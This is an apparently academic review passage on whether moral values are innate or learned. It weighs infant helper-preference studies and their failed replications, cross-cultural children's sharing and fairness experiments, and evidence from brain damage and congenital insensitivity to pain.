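A baby who likes watching things bounce would also choose the Helper, because the Climber bounced only after the Helper had pushed it to the top. Scarf and colleagues (2012), in *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?*, proposed this explanation and tested it by changing where the Climber bounced. When it bounced at the top, ten-month-olds preferred the Helper. When it bounced at the bottom, after the Hinderer had pushed it down, they preferred the Hinderer. When it bounced in both places, they had no preference.

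Hamlin replied that the infants in Scarf's study might not have known what the Climber wanted. In the videos, the Climber's loose pupils dropped, so it often seemed to look downhill. It moved at the same fast speed in both directions, kept climbing between the Helper's pushes, and started down before the Hinderer touched it. An infant who saw no failed attempt to reach the top would have no reason to see a push as help, and might choose based on the bounce instead.

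She showed videos from both laboratories to 48 infants aged 6 to 11 months. Of the 24 who saw her own videos, 20 chose the Helper, compared with only 9 of the 24 who saw Scarf's. The Climber bounced at the top in both, so the bounce alone was not enough to make infants choose the Helper. Because the videos differed in several ways, she made new ones for a second experiment. In one version the Climber looked uphill but never bounced, and in the other it bounced but its gaze was not fixed uphill. The infants' choices again favoured the social explanation.

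*Infants and toddlers leverage their understanding of action goals to evaluate agents* (Woo, 2023) supports the same explanation with a different procedure. In four experiments, children's preference between two helpers depended on how well children their age understood that one action can be a means to another.

Hamlin answers the objection well, but her experiment did not reproduce one of Scarf's results. Scarf's infants had preferred the Helper when the Climber bounced at the top, and Hamlin's infants, watching the same laboratory's videos, did not. Either the way a laboratory runs the test affects what infants choose, or samples of this size give unstable results.

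### Repeating the experiments

Other laboratories had trouble reproducing Hamlin's findings, even with her help. *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers* (Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues, 2015) used a show in which a puppet struggles to open a transparent box with a rattle inside. A second puppet helps to lift the lid, and a third slams it shut. In the original study, 12 of 16 nine-month-olds had chosen the helper. Salvadori and colleagues followed the published method as closely as they could, and 15 of 24 infants chose the helper. They then asked Hamlin for advice, and a new team played soft music, put animal stickers on the stage curtain and followed her detailed script for offering the puppets. This time, 12 of 24 infants chose the helper.

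Neither result differed reliably from chance. But 15 of 24 is 62.5 per cent, which isn't so far from 75, and a sample of 24 is too small to distinguish a weak preference from none.

Schlingloff and colleagues repeated the hill experiment with infants aged 14 to 16 months, using animated videos that Brandon Woo and Hamlin had made. They sent Hamlin recordings of their pilot sessions and began the main experiment only after she confirmed that their procedure was close enough to hers. The journal agreed to publish the paper before anyone there had seen the results, so a negative finding could not affect its decision. Sixteen of the 32 infants chose the Helper. The team calculated that this result was about 4.6 times as probable under the assumption that infants had no preference as under the assumption that every strength of preference was equally likely beforehand.

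With the same videos, Woo and Hamlin had found that 23 of 32 infants preferred the Helper. Combined with Schlingloff's sample, that makes 39 of 64 (61 per cent), and random choice would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in ten. Schlingloff's infants may have seen too little. They watched only six events, and their attention fell by 22 per cent, whereas Hamlin usually required a fall of 50 per cent. But infants whose attention fell more were no more likely to choose the Helper, and the same short procedure had worked in Hamlin's laboratory.

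ManyBabies, a network of infant laboratories that run the same experiment and pool their data, conducted a much larger test. Lucca and colleagues (2025) report in *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* that 37 laboratories on five continents tested 1,018 infants aged 5.5 to 10.5 months and included 567 in the analysis. In the social condition, 49.34 per cent chose the Helper. In the control condition, where the object on the hill was inanimate, 55.85 per cent chose the character that pushed it up. Neither percentage differed reliably from chance, and the two did not differ reliably from each other.

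If about half of the 567 infants saw the social version, the margin of error is roughly six percentage points. The true preference could be slightly above chance, but not close to the 93 per cent found in the original study. Because the laboratories were so widely spread, the experiment might also have shown that infants in different parts of the world agree about helpers, but it provided no evidence that they do.

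*Correction to “Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers”* (2025) corrects a secondary analysis of whether habituation affected infants' choices, and states that "No study conclusions are altered". The corrected analysis found no overall effect of habituation, but the evidence was weak, since the data were only 1.73 times as probable if habituation had no effect as if it had some effect.

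The laboratories excluded 44 per cent of the infants they tested, but such losses are common with babies. Hamlin had to exclude 30 infants to get the 48 in her comparison of videos. A more serious limit is that the infants showed no preference in either condition, so the results don't establish that a single reach, in these circumstances, would have revealed a preference if one existed.

### Five-day-old infants

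Even six-month-olds have seen adults help each other, and adults have helped them thousands of times. Geraci, Surian and colleagues (2025), in *Human newborns spontaneously attend to prosocial interactions*, therefore tested infants five days after birth, when they had much less of this experience. Earlier studies had shown that newborns look longer at faces than at scrambled faces and are more distressed by another newborn's cry than by their own, but not that they respond to how one agent treats another.

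Each newborn saw two looping videos side by side, in two trials of up to a minute each. The characters were plain grey balls without faces. In the first experiment, one video showed a ball approaching another, and the other showed it moving away. The second experiment used a simplified hill, on which one ball twice moved up and fell back before another ball pushed it to the top or to the bottom. In the control videos, the pushing or approaching ball moved exactly as before, but the other ball never moved by itself. Adults described the social videos in social terms more than 95 per cent of the time, and very few described the controls that way.

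A coder who did not know which videos the infants were watching timed their gaze. Each row of the table describes a separate group of 18 newborns.

| Experiment and version | Seconds on approach or upward push | Seconds on avoidance or downward push | Infants who looked longer at approach or upward push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, approach or avoidance | 44.5 | 25.1 | 14 of 18 |
| 1, control | 30.6 | 30.8 | 8 of 18 |
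| 2, helping or hindering | 45.6 | 30.1 | 14 of 18 |
| 2, control | 31.6 | 37.5 | 6 of 18 |
| 3, helping or hindering again | 45.2 | 28.2 | 14 of 18 |

The third experiment was a preregistered replication, with its plan published in advance. The team had intended to repeat the control as well, but Geraci was moving to another university and about to lose access to newborns, so she ran the social version first and never got to run the control. The control for helping therefore depends on 18 infants, who behaved a little oddly. They looked longer at the downward push in the first trial (22.8 seconds against 12.9), but the difference disappeared in the second. The preference for helping in that experiment also came entirely from the first trial, although it did not fade in the replication.

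These infants had almost certainly not learned from watching people help each other. In UBC Psychology's *Kindness counts—even to a five-day-old baby*, Hamlin, one of the researchers, responds to the worry about newborn eyesight by saying that newborns see fairly well close up and that the team showed the videos right in front of their faces. Hamlin also says the study "doesn't settle that debate" about whether morality is innate.

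It is less clear what the newborns responded to. In the helping video, the ball ends up going the way it had been trying to go, while in the hindering video it goes the opposite way. Newborns might simply prefer to watch movement that continues in the same direction. The control can't rule this out, because its ball never moves by itself and so has no earlier direction to continue. Geraci and colleagues raise the related possibility that infants favour agents who align themselves with others, by matching their actions or adopting their goals, without any sense that this is good.

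### Looking, reaching and pooled results

Reaching for a puppet shows a choice more clearly than looking at it does, but each infant gives only one yes-or-no answer, which many things can affect. For example, in Salvadori's second experiment, 17 of 24 infants chose the puppet on their right, a stronger tendency than any preference they showed for the helper.

Looking times provide more information from each infant, but people look at things for reasons other than approval. In the original hill study, the ten-month-olds looked longer when the Climber later approached the Hinderer, and the researchers interpreted this as surprise. Geraci and colleagues interpreted newborns' longer looking as preference. Older infants don't seem to find helping more interesting to watch than hindering. Hamlin's 6- to 11-month-olds paid equal attention to both, and Schlingloff's infants looked at the final scene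 for 11.4 seconds after each. These results don't contradict the newborn findings, because the older infants saw one event at a time while the newborns saw two at once, but they make it hard to describe the newborns' gaze as an early form of the older infants' choices.

Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026), in *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, measured how long infants looked at each puppet. They tested 141 eleven-month-olds over video calls, with no experimenter in the room to hold the puppets. In the recorded shows, a puppet lost its ball and another puppet either returned it or took it away. When each puppet always behaved the same way, infants looked longer at the helper.

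The infants did worse when a character's behaviour varied. In the second experiment, the inconsistent characters acted one way four times and then the opposite way once. Infants favoured the more helpful character in one of the planned analyses but not in the others. They did not look longer after the change, so they may have missed it and judged the character on its first four actions. In the third experiment, the one opposite act came first, and the infants had no reliable preference. Earlier studies with the box also found that when characters were inconsistent, infants of 15 to 18 months preferred the more helpful one but infants in their first year did not.

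In 2018, Francesco Margoni and Luca Surian tried to settle the dispute by pooling 26 published and unpublished studies, and found an overall preference for helpful characters. They also warned that researchers might have left negative results unpublished, and they found that Hamlin and her collaborators tended to get larger effects than independent laboratories. Perhaps her group is better at keeping infants calm and attentive. But Salvadori and Schlingloff both followed her advice and still found no preference, so if skill explains the difference, no one has yet put that skill into instructions that other laboratories can follow.

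Woo and colleagues say that the overall preference is robust in current meta-analyses even when these include the failures, citing Margoni and Surian (2018) and later work by Margoni and Tan. The 2018 analysis can't have included Schlingloff's result or the ManyBabies one, so only the later work can support the claim for those failures. Pooling many small studies also doesn't remove a bias they share. For the hill scenario, the ManyBabies experiment is better evidence than any average, because its laboratories committed to one method and reported the result whatever it was. The meta-analyses are more useful for comparing scenarios, and suggest that infants prefer helpers more strongly in the ball show, which ManyBabies did not test, than in the box show.

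### From a preference to a value

Even if infants prefer helpers, they may be doing something much simpler than an adult who values helping. The adult thinks other people ought to help, blames those who hinder, and may feel guilty about failing to help. An infant who reaches for the helper may only want a useful companion. People choose a reliable plumber for much the same reason, usually without thinking they are making a moral judgment.

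Some experiments, reviewed by Salvadori and colleagues, suggest that infants also consider characters' intentions, knowledge and past behavior. By eight months, infants preferred a character who tried and failed to help over one who tried and failed to hinder. By ten months, they preferred helpers only if the characters knew which object the protagonist wanted. Infants as young as four and a half months preferred a character who hindered someone who had earlier hindered another. This last preference would matter most, because adults don't approve of all help, such as holding a ladder for a burglar. According to Hamlin's review, toddlers in their second year also acted on their preferences, helping helpers and directing unkind acts at hinderers. But much of this evidence comes from Hamlin's group and from the kind of small reaching experiment that has been hardest to replicate.

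Very few of these experiments show which values infants put first. For example, when a character returns a ball or takes it away, the infant doesn't have to weigh kindness against loyalty, ownership or a parent's authority. Adults from different societies could all have started with a preference for helpers and still disagree about most hard cases. A result such as 60 per cent choosing the helper also doesn't measure how many infants agree. Each infant usually chooses once, so the result could mean that every infant has a weak preference, or that a few have a strong one and the rest choose at random.

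The ManyBabies result applies to one scenario and one measure in infants under 11 months. It does not refute the newborn study or the experiments with the ball, and it is little evidence on whether infants prefer characters who comfort others or divide things fairly. But it makes any small study of this kind less convincing until an independent laboratory has repeated it.

The result also does not show that social evaluation is learned, since an innate trait can appear late. But if infants reliably prefer helpers only from 15 or 18 months, the evidence is less useful for judging the role of language. By that age, most children understand many words and have often heard adults praise and scold, so the preference could have come from what adults said to them.

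## Children growing up in different societies

By about the age of four, children can follow instructions and make choices that involve giving something up. Researchers can therefore give the same task to children in very different places and compare them at each age. If people's values come from inheritance or from experiences all infants share, young children everywhere should resemble one another and become less alike as they learn local rules. If values come from local training, children should differ as soon as that training takes effect, and agreement between adults in distant societies would have to develop later, perhaps because both societies face the same problems.

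### Refusing an unequal share

The inequity game measures what a child will give up to avoid unequal shares. *The ontogeny of fairness in seven societies* (Blake, McAuliffe and colleagues, 2015) used it with 866 pairs of children aged 4 to 15 in Canada, India, Mexico, Peru, Senegal, Uganda and the United States.

Two children sit facing each other, each with a tray of treats, and one decides whether both get their treats or neither does. If she pulls a green handle, the trays tip outward to the children. If she pulls a red one, all the treats fall into a bowl in the middle. Each decider plays 16 rounds. In half of them, each child is offered one treat. In the other half, some deciders are offered one treat and their partners four, and the rest are offered four and their partners one.

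The child who decides gets nothing whenever she refuses, so if she refuses unequal shares more often than equal ones, she is giving up her own share to avoid inequality. She isn't being generous, because her partner loses out too.

Children in all seven societies came to refuse the smaller share, by age 4 to 6 in the United States and Canada but only by about 10 in a Maya village in Mexico. Children in just three, the United States, Canada and Uganda, also came to refuse the larger share, several years later.

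How much a child gives up by refusing helps to explain the difference. A child who refuses one treat when her partner would get four loses little and stops a rival from getting ahead. A child who refuses four treats gives up a lot to prevent an inequality that favours her. Blake and colleagues consider two explanations for refusing the smaller share. Children may be applying a norm of fairness to themselves first, or they may be protecting their status, in which case they should start refusing earlier where children compete more. Many of the Mexican pairs already knew each other and lived in a small community, so they may have felt less envy. Frustration may also contribute. *The ontogeny of children's social emotions in response to (un)fairness* notes that people reject a poor share even when nobody else's share depends on their decision.

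Refusing the larger share is better evidence of a norm than refusing the smaller one, because a self-interested or spiteful child would accept the larger share. Children in Western cities may learn the norm from adults who trade with strangers and expect equal treatment, or they may want to look like good partners. Neither account explains the Ugandan result well. The schools there had frequent contact with Western teachers and researchers, who could have passed on the norm, but Blake and colleagues had no direct evidence that they did. Children in the other four societies may still acquire the norm when they grow up.

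The ages at which children refuse unequal shares vary even among rich countries. *Social Influences on Inequity Aversion in Children* (McAuliffe, Blake and colleagues, 2013) reports that children refuse to get less than another child from about age 4, and refuse to get more from about 8. But *No Signs of Inclusive Fitness or Reciprocal Altruism in Advantageous Inequity Aversion* (Antfolk, Marklund and colleagues, 2023) found that Finnish five-year-olds would already throw something away rather than keep more than their share.

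Children in all seven societies protest at getting less than someone else, but protesting commits them to very little about how to treat other people. Two strangers could therefore both protest without sharing the value that nobody should get less.

### Sharing when it costs something

*Ontogeny of prosocial behavior across diverse societies* (House, Silk and colleagues, 2013) tested 326 children aged 3 to 14 and 120 adults. The children lived in Los Angeles, on Yasawa Island in Fiji, and among the Aka of the Central African Republic, the Himba of Namibia, the Shuar of Ecuador and the Martu of Australia. These groups include hunter-gatherers, herders and small-scale farmers, none of whom took part in the inequity game.

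Each child chose between two trays of food while another child sat opposite. In one game, the child could keep two pieces and give none, or keep one and give one. In the other, the child got one piece either way and only decided whether the other child got one too. The children also faced the same choices with nobody opposite, so the researchers could check that they weren't just picking the tray that looked nicer.

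In the game where children lost nothing by giving, those in all six societies gave more often as they got older, and the societies differed little. In the game where giving meant keeping less for themselves, children in all six at first became less willing to share. From middle childhood, which begins at around six, they moved towards what adults in their own society did, and the differences between societies grew.

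The evidence for early similarity is weaker than the evidence for later divergence. Only about 100 of the children were under six, and the statistical method pulls each society's estimate towards the overall average, which can hide small differences. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature to the Shared Intentionality Theory* describes an experiment by Philippe Rochat and colleagues in which children aged three and five from seven cultures divided six or seven pieces of food between themselves and an adult. Keeping everything was the most common response in four of the cultures but not in the other three, so some differences may exist well before middle childhood.

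Children may also know a norm for years before they act on it. House and colleagues cite a study in which American three- and four-year-olds said that they and others should split rewards equally, but children did not do so until they were seven or eight. The younger children already agreed with adults about how to split the rewards but lacked the motivation to give up part of their own. The later divergence between societies may therefore begin when children become willing to follow local norms, rather than when they learn them.

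### Telling children what is right

In a later experiment that added an instruction, House, Kanngiesser and colleagues (2019), in *Universal norm psychology leads to societal diversity in prosocial behaviour and development*, tested 833 children aged 4 to 17 and 255 adults in eight societies. These were cities in Germany, Argentina, the United States and India, and smaller communities of Wichí in Argentina, Shuar in Ecuador, Tannese in Vanuatu and Hadza in Tanzania. The choice was again between keeping two rewards and keeping one while giving one away, but the recipient was now anonymous and absent.

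Before choosing, each participant watched a video of a local adult talking about the two options. In one version, the adult said that sharing was right and keeping both rewards was wrong. In the second, the adult said the opposite, and in the third, that both were OK. The adult never made a choice in the video, so children had no action to copy.

All the adults and some of the children saw the version in which both options were OK. About 54 per cent of adults in Phoenix shared, compared with about 20 per cent of Shuar and Hadza adults. Children's choices began to resemble those of local adults at about age 8, and the relationship became reliable at about 10. Younger children's choices also differed between societies. Those in Berlin and La Plata were the least likely to share, even though adults in those two cities were the most likely to. The fall in sharing before middle childhood that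 had been found earlier did not reappear, perhaps because the recipient was no longer sitting opposite.

Children in six of the societies also saw the other two videos, and what the adult said made a large difference to whether they shared. House and colleagues estimate that a child with a 25 per cent chance of sharing after the neutral video would have about a 59 per cent chance after hearing that sharing was right, and about an 11 per cent chance after hearing that it was wrong. When the societies were combined, the effect of the generous message became reliable at about age 6 or 7, though in Berlin and Phoenix it was already present by age 4. The effect grew modestly with age, but there was little sign that the selfish message worked better on older children.

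The researchers conclude that children everywhere develop a similar readiness to respond to norms, and that this readiness leads to different behaviour where the norms differ. The experiment supports the claim about readiness fairly well. Speech also had a direct role, since the videos differed only in what an adult said, and a few sentences could move children towards selfishness as well as generosity.

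Some of the children may have been obeying adults. Just before they chose, the experimenter checked their understanding by pointing to each option and asking whether it was right or wrong, so they had repeated the message to an adult. House and colleagues suggest that young children in Berlin and Phoenix may have treated the message as "what adults want them to do". Every message was spoken, so the experiment doesn't show whether children would pick up a new norm as readily from watching people in silence.

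### Helping, honesty and punishment

Children agree more closely when being good requires little sacrifice. In *Children from six cultures reliably help their peers*, Zeidler, Schäfer and colleagues (2026) watched 336 children aged 4 to 9 in Germany, Namibia, Kenya, Bolivia and Argentina. One child played a marble game while another, who had already played it, watched from a few metres away. Sometimes the container broke and the marbles spilled, which the player could deal with alone. At other times a box wouldn't open, and only the watching child knew how to open it.

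The estimated chance that the watching child would help with the box ranged from 75 per cent among the Kikuyu of Kenya to 88 per cent among the Quechua of Bolivia, and it stayed about the same from age 4 to 9. The chance of helping with the marbles ranged from 45 to 76 per cent. It fell by at least 20 percentage points over the same ages in every society, apparently because older children had noticed that this help wasn't needed.

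Culture affected how the children helped. German parents tend to explain things in words, while children in the other communities learn more by watching and joining in. In about a third of the box problems, German children both explained the solution and opened the box themselves, compared with 7 to 12 per cent elsewhere. But they were no more likely than the other children to give only an explanation.

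Children's behaviour also comes to follow local norms in tasks other than dividing food, even when this means giving something up. In *The emergence of cooperative behaviors, norms, and strategies across five diverse societies*, Amir, Ahl and colleagues (2026) studied fairness, trustworthiness, forgiveness and honesty in more than 400 children aged 5 to 13 from the United States, Canada, Peru, Uganda and the Shuar communities of Ecuador. They also asked other children and adults what people ought to do. According to Boston College, younger children tended to be self-interested, while older children's behaviour began to reflect those local judgments.

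Children will also act against someone who shares unfairly with a third person. McAuliffe, Bangayan and colleagues (2025), in *Across six societies children engage in costly third-party punishment of unfair sharing*, tested 535 children aged 5 to 15 and found that children in all six societies punished unfair sharing, some even when they had to sacrifice something to do so. Children in Canada and the United States punished more when it required no sacrifice, while Ugandan children punished selfishness more when it did. ASU News' *A universal human psychological response* (2020) describes a companion study by House's team, also in six societies, which found similarities in how children's punishment develops and responds to norms.

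### Moral rules and conventions

Games show what children do, but not whether they think a norm applies to everyone. The psychologist Elliot Turiel studied this by asking children whether acts such as hitting a classmate or wearing pyjamas to school would still be wrong if the teacher allowed them, or in another school or country. Children tended to say that hitting would still be wrong, but that pyjamas would be fine if the teacher allowed them. Turiel called rules like the one against hitting moral, because they protect people's welfare and rights, and rules like the one against pyjamas conventional. He put personal choices in a third domain.

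Children begin to distinguish moral rules from conventions very young. Judith Smetana and Julie Braeges found signs of this in toddlers in 1990, and House and colleagues list it among the abilities that appear between 18 months and 4 years. Turiel thought that children work out the distinction from experience rather than being born with it. They can see that a child who gets hit cries whether or not there is a rule against hitting, and that wearing pyjamas hurts nobody.

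The anthropologist Richard Shweder challenged the distinction between moral rules and social conventions by comparing Indian and American children and adults. Brahmin children in the Indian city of Bhubaneswar considered it an extremely serious wrong for an eldest son to have his hair cut and eat chicken the day after his father died. Most Americans would call this a matter of custom or personal choice. Shweder later proposed that people everywhere draw on three ethics, of autonomy, community and divinity, but that societies weight them differently.

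Turiel and his colleagues replied that the disagreement might be about facts. If eating chicken harms the dead father's soul, then the son has hurt someone, and an American who believed this would condemn him too. The two groups would then share a value but reach different verdicts. Jonathan Haidt, Silvia Koller and Maria Dias tested this kind of reply in Brazil and the United States with acts that were meant to be harmless, such as cleaning a toilet with the national flag. Many people still condemned the acts as wrong everywhere, and their feelings about an act predicted their judgments better than their beliefs about harm did. Social class also made more difference than nationality, so national culture or language alone can't explain the differences between countries.

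Daniel Kelly, Stephen Stich and colleagues made the opposite challenge in 2007 by looking for harmful acts that people treat as conventional. They asked adults about a ship's officer who whipped a sailor for being drunk on watch. People were more willing to accept the whipping if it happened 300 years ago, when the practice was normal, than if it happened today. So people don't always treat rules against harm as holding regardless of time and custom, although the participants were adults and may have learned to make such allowances.

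Bentahila, Fontaine and Pennequin (2021), in *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment*, conclude from the Indian and Brazilian studies that the distinction does not apply to those populations. That goes further than the evidence. People who treat rules about food and mourning as moral may still recognize that some rules are only local, but count fewer rules as local. The studies do undermine the idea that all children end up sorting the same acts in the same way.

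### Maturation, experience and instruction

Three developmental causes could produce these patterns. Children's brains and bodies mature, which may give them the self-control to turn down a treat. Children also share experiences, such as depending on adults, playing with other children and fighting over toys. Finally, adults teach them by explaining, praising and scolding.

Children in the Maya village began refusing a smaller share years later than children in Boston, so maturation alone does not explain the change. Children may still need to reach a certain age before they can bear to give up food for a rule, whichever rule they have learned.

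Common experience is harder to isolate because no society raises children without it, but researchers can compare places where children get different amounts of it. In the communities that Zeidler and colleagues studied, German families had an average of 1.5 children and Samburu families in Kenya had 6.3. German children were rarely away from adults, while Samburu children spent much of their time with other children and had far more chores. Yet German children had an estimated 85 per cent chance of helping with the box, and Samburu children 81 per cent. Large differences in siblings, supervision and chores seem to matter little for help that takes little effort, though every child in the study had probably had enough company to learn to help.

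House and colleagues assigned children to the videos at random, so the videos provide the best evidence on instruction. This evidence shows that instruction can change what children do, but not that it causes the everyday differences between societies. Children's choices followed both what local adults chose and what those adults called correct, and the researchers couldn't separate the two. Children might be listening to adults or copying them, or both generations might be responding to the same shortages and markets. Studying deaf children who gain access to a sign language late could help separate the effects of talk from those of the rest of growing up.

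These experiments also compare younger children with older ones instead of following the same children as they grow. If a village gets its first school, its ten-year-olds and five-year-olds may differ because they have had different childhoods. Older research on moral reasoning partly avoids this problem. Lawrence Kohlberg proposed that children first obey rules from fear of punishment, then to win approval and keep order, and that some later appeal to general principles. Bentahila and colleagues describe a review of 45 studies in 27 countries, including some studies that followed people over time. It found the first two kinds of reasoning in every culture. But Kohlberg studied the form of people's reasons, and two children who both want approval may live in communities that approve of different things. A common order also need not come from maturation, because small children everywhere depend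 on adults who can punish them, and older ones have more to gain from being liked.

One natural experiment suggests that experience and age work together. House and colleagues report research on children who lived through civil war. Those exposed to it between ages 7 and 12 later shared much more equally, and the change seemed to last, while those exposed between 3 and 6 showed no such change. Neither maturation nor experience alone can explain why war made a difference only for the older children. They may have been old enough to understand what was happening, or to take in what adults said about standing together.

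## Evidence from the body, the brain and genes

The children in these experiments all had similar bodies. To find out how much values depend on the body, researchers have therefore studied people who lack a particular bodily feeling or have an injury to a part of the brain involved in feelings. If similar bodies produce similar values, these people should judge differently from other people where the missing feeling matters.

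### Somatic markers

The best-known account of how the body could shape what a person values is the somatic ("bodily") marker hypothesis, proposed by the neurologist Antonio Damasio. *Emotion, rationality, and decision-making* describes its main steps, which can be illustrated with the example of a child who grabs toys.

1. An event produces a reaction in the body. The child grabs a toy, her father shouts, and her heart speeds up and her stomach tightens.
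2. Her brain registers these changes, and she feels them as fright or shame.
3. Her brain stores a link between the feeling and that kind of situation. Damasio thinks this depends on the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which lies in the middle of the frontal lobes, just above the eyes.
4. When she next wants another child's toy, the link brings back some of the feeling before she has thought about the consequences. It steers her away from grabbing, and she only has to choose among the options that remain.

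Her heart doesn't have to speed up again in the last step. According to *Unconscious knowledge*, the link more often recreates the feeling within the brain, through what Damasio calls an "as-if body loop". People would therefore need a body to acquire markers but could often use them without a new signal from it. Damasio and Kingson Man have since argued for building machines that must maintain a vulnerable body of their own.

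The hypothesis predicts agreement only where people's bodies have reacted to the same things. Being hit hurts people everywhere, so they could all come to feel bad about hitting. But a child whose father shouted at her for sharing would learn, by the same mechanism, to feel bad about sharing.

Damasio's group tested the mechanism with a card game. Players draw from four decks. Two pay large sums but lose money in the long run, and the other two pay less but leave the player ahead. Healthy players come to prefer the better decks, and they begin to sweat slightly just before they choose from a bad one. As *Decision-making and performance in the Iowa Gambling Task* explains, people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex sweat when they win or lose, but they don't develop this warning response and they keep choosing the bad decks.

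The sweating may not be what guides the healthy players. In 2004 Tiago Maia and James McClelland questioned players more closely during the game and found that by the time players chose well, they could nearly always say which decks were better. Defenders of the hypothesis accept that players reason, but they think the feeling comes first and contributes to the knowledge. The game also tests only whether people look after their own money. *Response to Hypothetical Social Scenarios in Individuals with Traumatic Brain Injury* extends the idea to selfishness, which usually brings an immediate benefit and a later disadvantage. On this account, someone without markers can know about the disadvantage but has no bad feeling to hold him back.

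### Damage to the prefrontal cortex

Adults who injure the ventromedial prefrontal cortex often change in character. Schneider and Koenigs (2017) review cases going back to early reports of patients who became emotionally flat, made poor decisions and behaved inappropriately with other people. *Behavioral effects of congenital ventromedial prefrontal cortex malformation* reports that such patients usually do well on tests of language, memory and intelligence but become self-centred and lose much of their empathy. Many can still state the rules they break, and can work out what someone should do in a social situation an experimenter describes. *Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Is Critical for Helping Others Who Are Suffering* (Beadle, Paradiso and Tranel, 2018) links the same damage to a failure to help people in distress.

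These patients seem to have kept their moral judgments but lost the motivation that normally accompanies them. This is a problem for Prinz's view that anyone who judges an act wrong is disposed to feel guilty about doing it. The philosopher Adina Roskies argued in 2003 that the patients are counterexamples to any theory on which moral judgments must motivate. Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine replied that the patients had only answered questions about imaginary cases. A man may say in a clinic that it is wrong to insult a colleague, yet not judge that he is doing anything wrong when he does so in a quarrel. This is a good reply because the tests were entirely verbal and gave the patients time to think. But even on this reading, people can retain moral knowledge learned years ago while losing much of the feeling that makes them act on it.

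Some of their moral judgments do change. *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making* reports that these patients are more willing than other people to endorse harming one person to benefit more people, as in the footbridge dilemma. Healthy people who sweat more in response to such dilemmas are less willing to endorse the harm, and the patients do not show this sweating response when they endorse it.

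Damage elsewhere in the brain can have the opposite effect. McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016), in *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, tested people with damage to the hippocampus, which is important for memory and for imagining scenes. These patients were less likely than healthy people to approve of sacrificing one person, and skin measurements showed stronger emotional arousal. So brain injury doesn't in general make people more willing to sacrifice someone. In both groups of patients, the verdicts changed along with the strength of the bodily reaction. This would be expected if the reaction helps to produce the verdict, although an injury might also change the two separately.

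Damage in infancy appears to do more harm. In 1999 Damasio's group described two adults whose prefrontal cortex had been damaged before they were 16 months old. A car had run over one when she was 15 months old, and she seemed to recover within days. By age three she hardly responded to punishment. As a teenager she stole from her family and other children, lied constantly and attacked people, and she never expressed guilt. Surgeons had removed a tumour from the other patient's right frontal lobe when he was three months old. He grew up to steal, threaten people and run up large debts, also without remorse.

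Both patients had normal intelligence and language. But when given moral dilemmas, they reasoned mostly about how to avoid punishment, as children of about ten typically do. Adults with later injuries can usually give the ordinary answers to these dilemmas. The researchers had studied more than 25 such adults, who generally did not steal or attack people. Their poor decisions mostly hurt them rather than others.

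Taber-Thomas, Asp and colleagues (2014), in *Arrested development*, found a similar contrast when patients judged self-serving acts that break a moral rule. Patients with early brain damage accepted such acts more readily than usual, while those injured as adults rejected them as other people do.

Both patients described in 1999 had stable homes, college-educated parents and siblings who behaved normally. Adults had told them the rules for years in a language they understood, but they did not acquire their siblings' values. If these cases are typical, talk is not enough to transmit values to a child who lacks the usual emotional response to reward and punishment. The adult cases suggest that a person who has already learned the rules can still state them without that response.

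Two patients are a very small sample, and clinics are more likely to see those who get into trouble. In a later series of seven people with early prefrontal damage, five fitted the pattern, one had social problems along with wider intellectual ones, and one had no significant impairment. Childhood injuries outside the frontal lobes did not produce the pattern. The injury may also disrupt learning from consequences in general rather than anything specific to morality. That would fit Heyes's view that people comply with norms partly through learning from reward. All of these people also had ordinary bodies. The two patients described in 1999 sweated normally at a sudden loud noise, so they had the bodily reaction but did not learn to connect it with what they were about to do.

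### People born unable to feel pain

People with congenital insensitivity to pain, a rare inherited condition, never feel physical pain, and they burn and cut themselves without noticing. If people condemn cruelty because they know from experience what pain is like, those with this condition should be less troubled by injuries to others.

Nicolas Danziger and colleagues tested this in *Is pain the price of empathy?* (2006) with three kinds of material.

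| What participants judged | People unable to feel pain, compared with others |
|---|---|
| Painful situations described in words | Similar ratings |
| Faces showing pain | Very similar readiness to infer pain |
| Videos of injuries, with no visible or audible reaction | Lower and more varied ratings, and weaker distress |

People with the condition could therefore judge an injury much as others do if somebody described it or if they could see the victim's face, but they underestimated the pain when they had to infer it from the injury alone. Those who scored higher on emotional empathy gave higher pain ratings for faces and injuries. The researchers found no such relationship in the comparison group. People without the condition may not need much empathy to see that a trapped finger hurts, because they remember the pain of trapping their own.

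Danziger's group then scanned the brains of 13 people with the condition and 13 without it while they watched injuries and pained faces. Jarrett (2009), in *The empathic powers of those who can't feel pain*, reports that the sight of pain activated the insula and part of the cingulate cortex in both groups. Many researchers had taken this activity as a sign that observers simulate another person's pain with their own pain system. That can't be the whole explanation if the areas also respond in people who have never felt pain. At least one of the areas does seem to matter, since Gu, Gao and colleagues (2012), in *Anterior insular cortex is necessary for empathetic pain perception*, found that people with damage to the front of the insula are worse at perceiving pain in others. Danziger and colleagues suggest that the activity reflects how upsetting the scene is. Among people with the condition,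 those with higher empathy scores had more activity in regions involved in taking another person's perspective, which may be how they compensate.

People who cannot feel physical pain may also draw on other kinds of suffering. *Clinical features for diagnosis and management of patients with PRDM12 congenital insensitivity* describes five people with one genetic form of the condition who had a full range of emotions, including painful ones, and normal feelings of touch, itch and tickle. Someone who has grieved or felt lonely knows what it is like to want a feeling to stop, even if they have never felt the pain of a burn.

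Lamm, Meltzoff and Decety (2009) asked ordinary observers to empathize with patients who felt no pain during surgical procedures but found a soft touch painful. The observers' insula and cingulate cortex responded to these patients' pain much as they did to pain of the familiar kind. Temporary changes in a person's own pain don't affect empathy in any simple way. In *Placebo Analgesia Does Not Reduce Empathy for Naturalistic Depictions of Others’ Pain*, 45 people who were persuaded that a gel had numbed their right hand felt less pain there, but they reported no less empathy when they saw other people's right hands in painful situations. More pain doesn't reliably make people kinder either. *Chronic Pain Modulates Empathic Responses in People with Spinal Cord Injury* found, in a small group, that those who rated their chronic pain as more unpleasant reported less concern for others.

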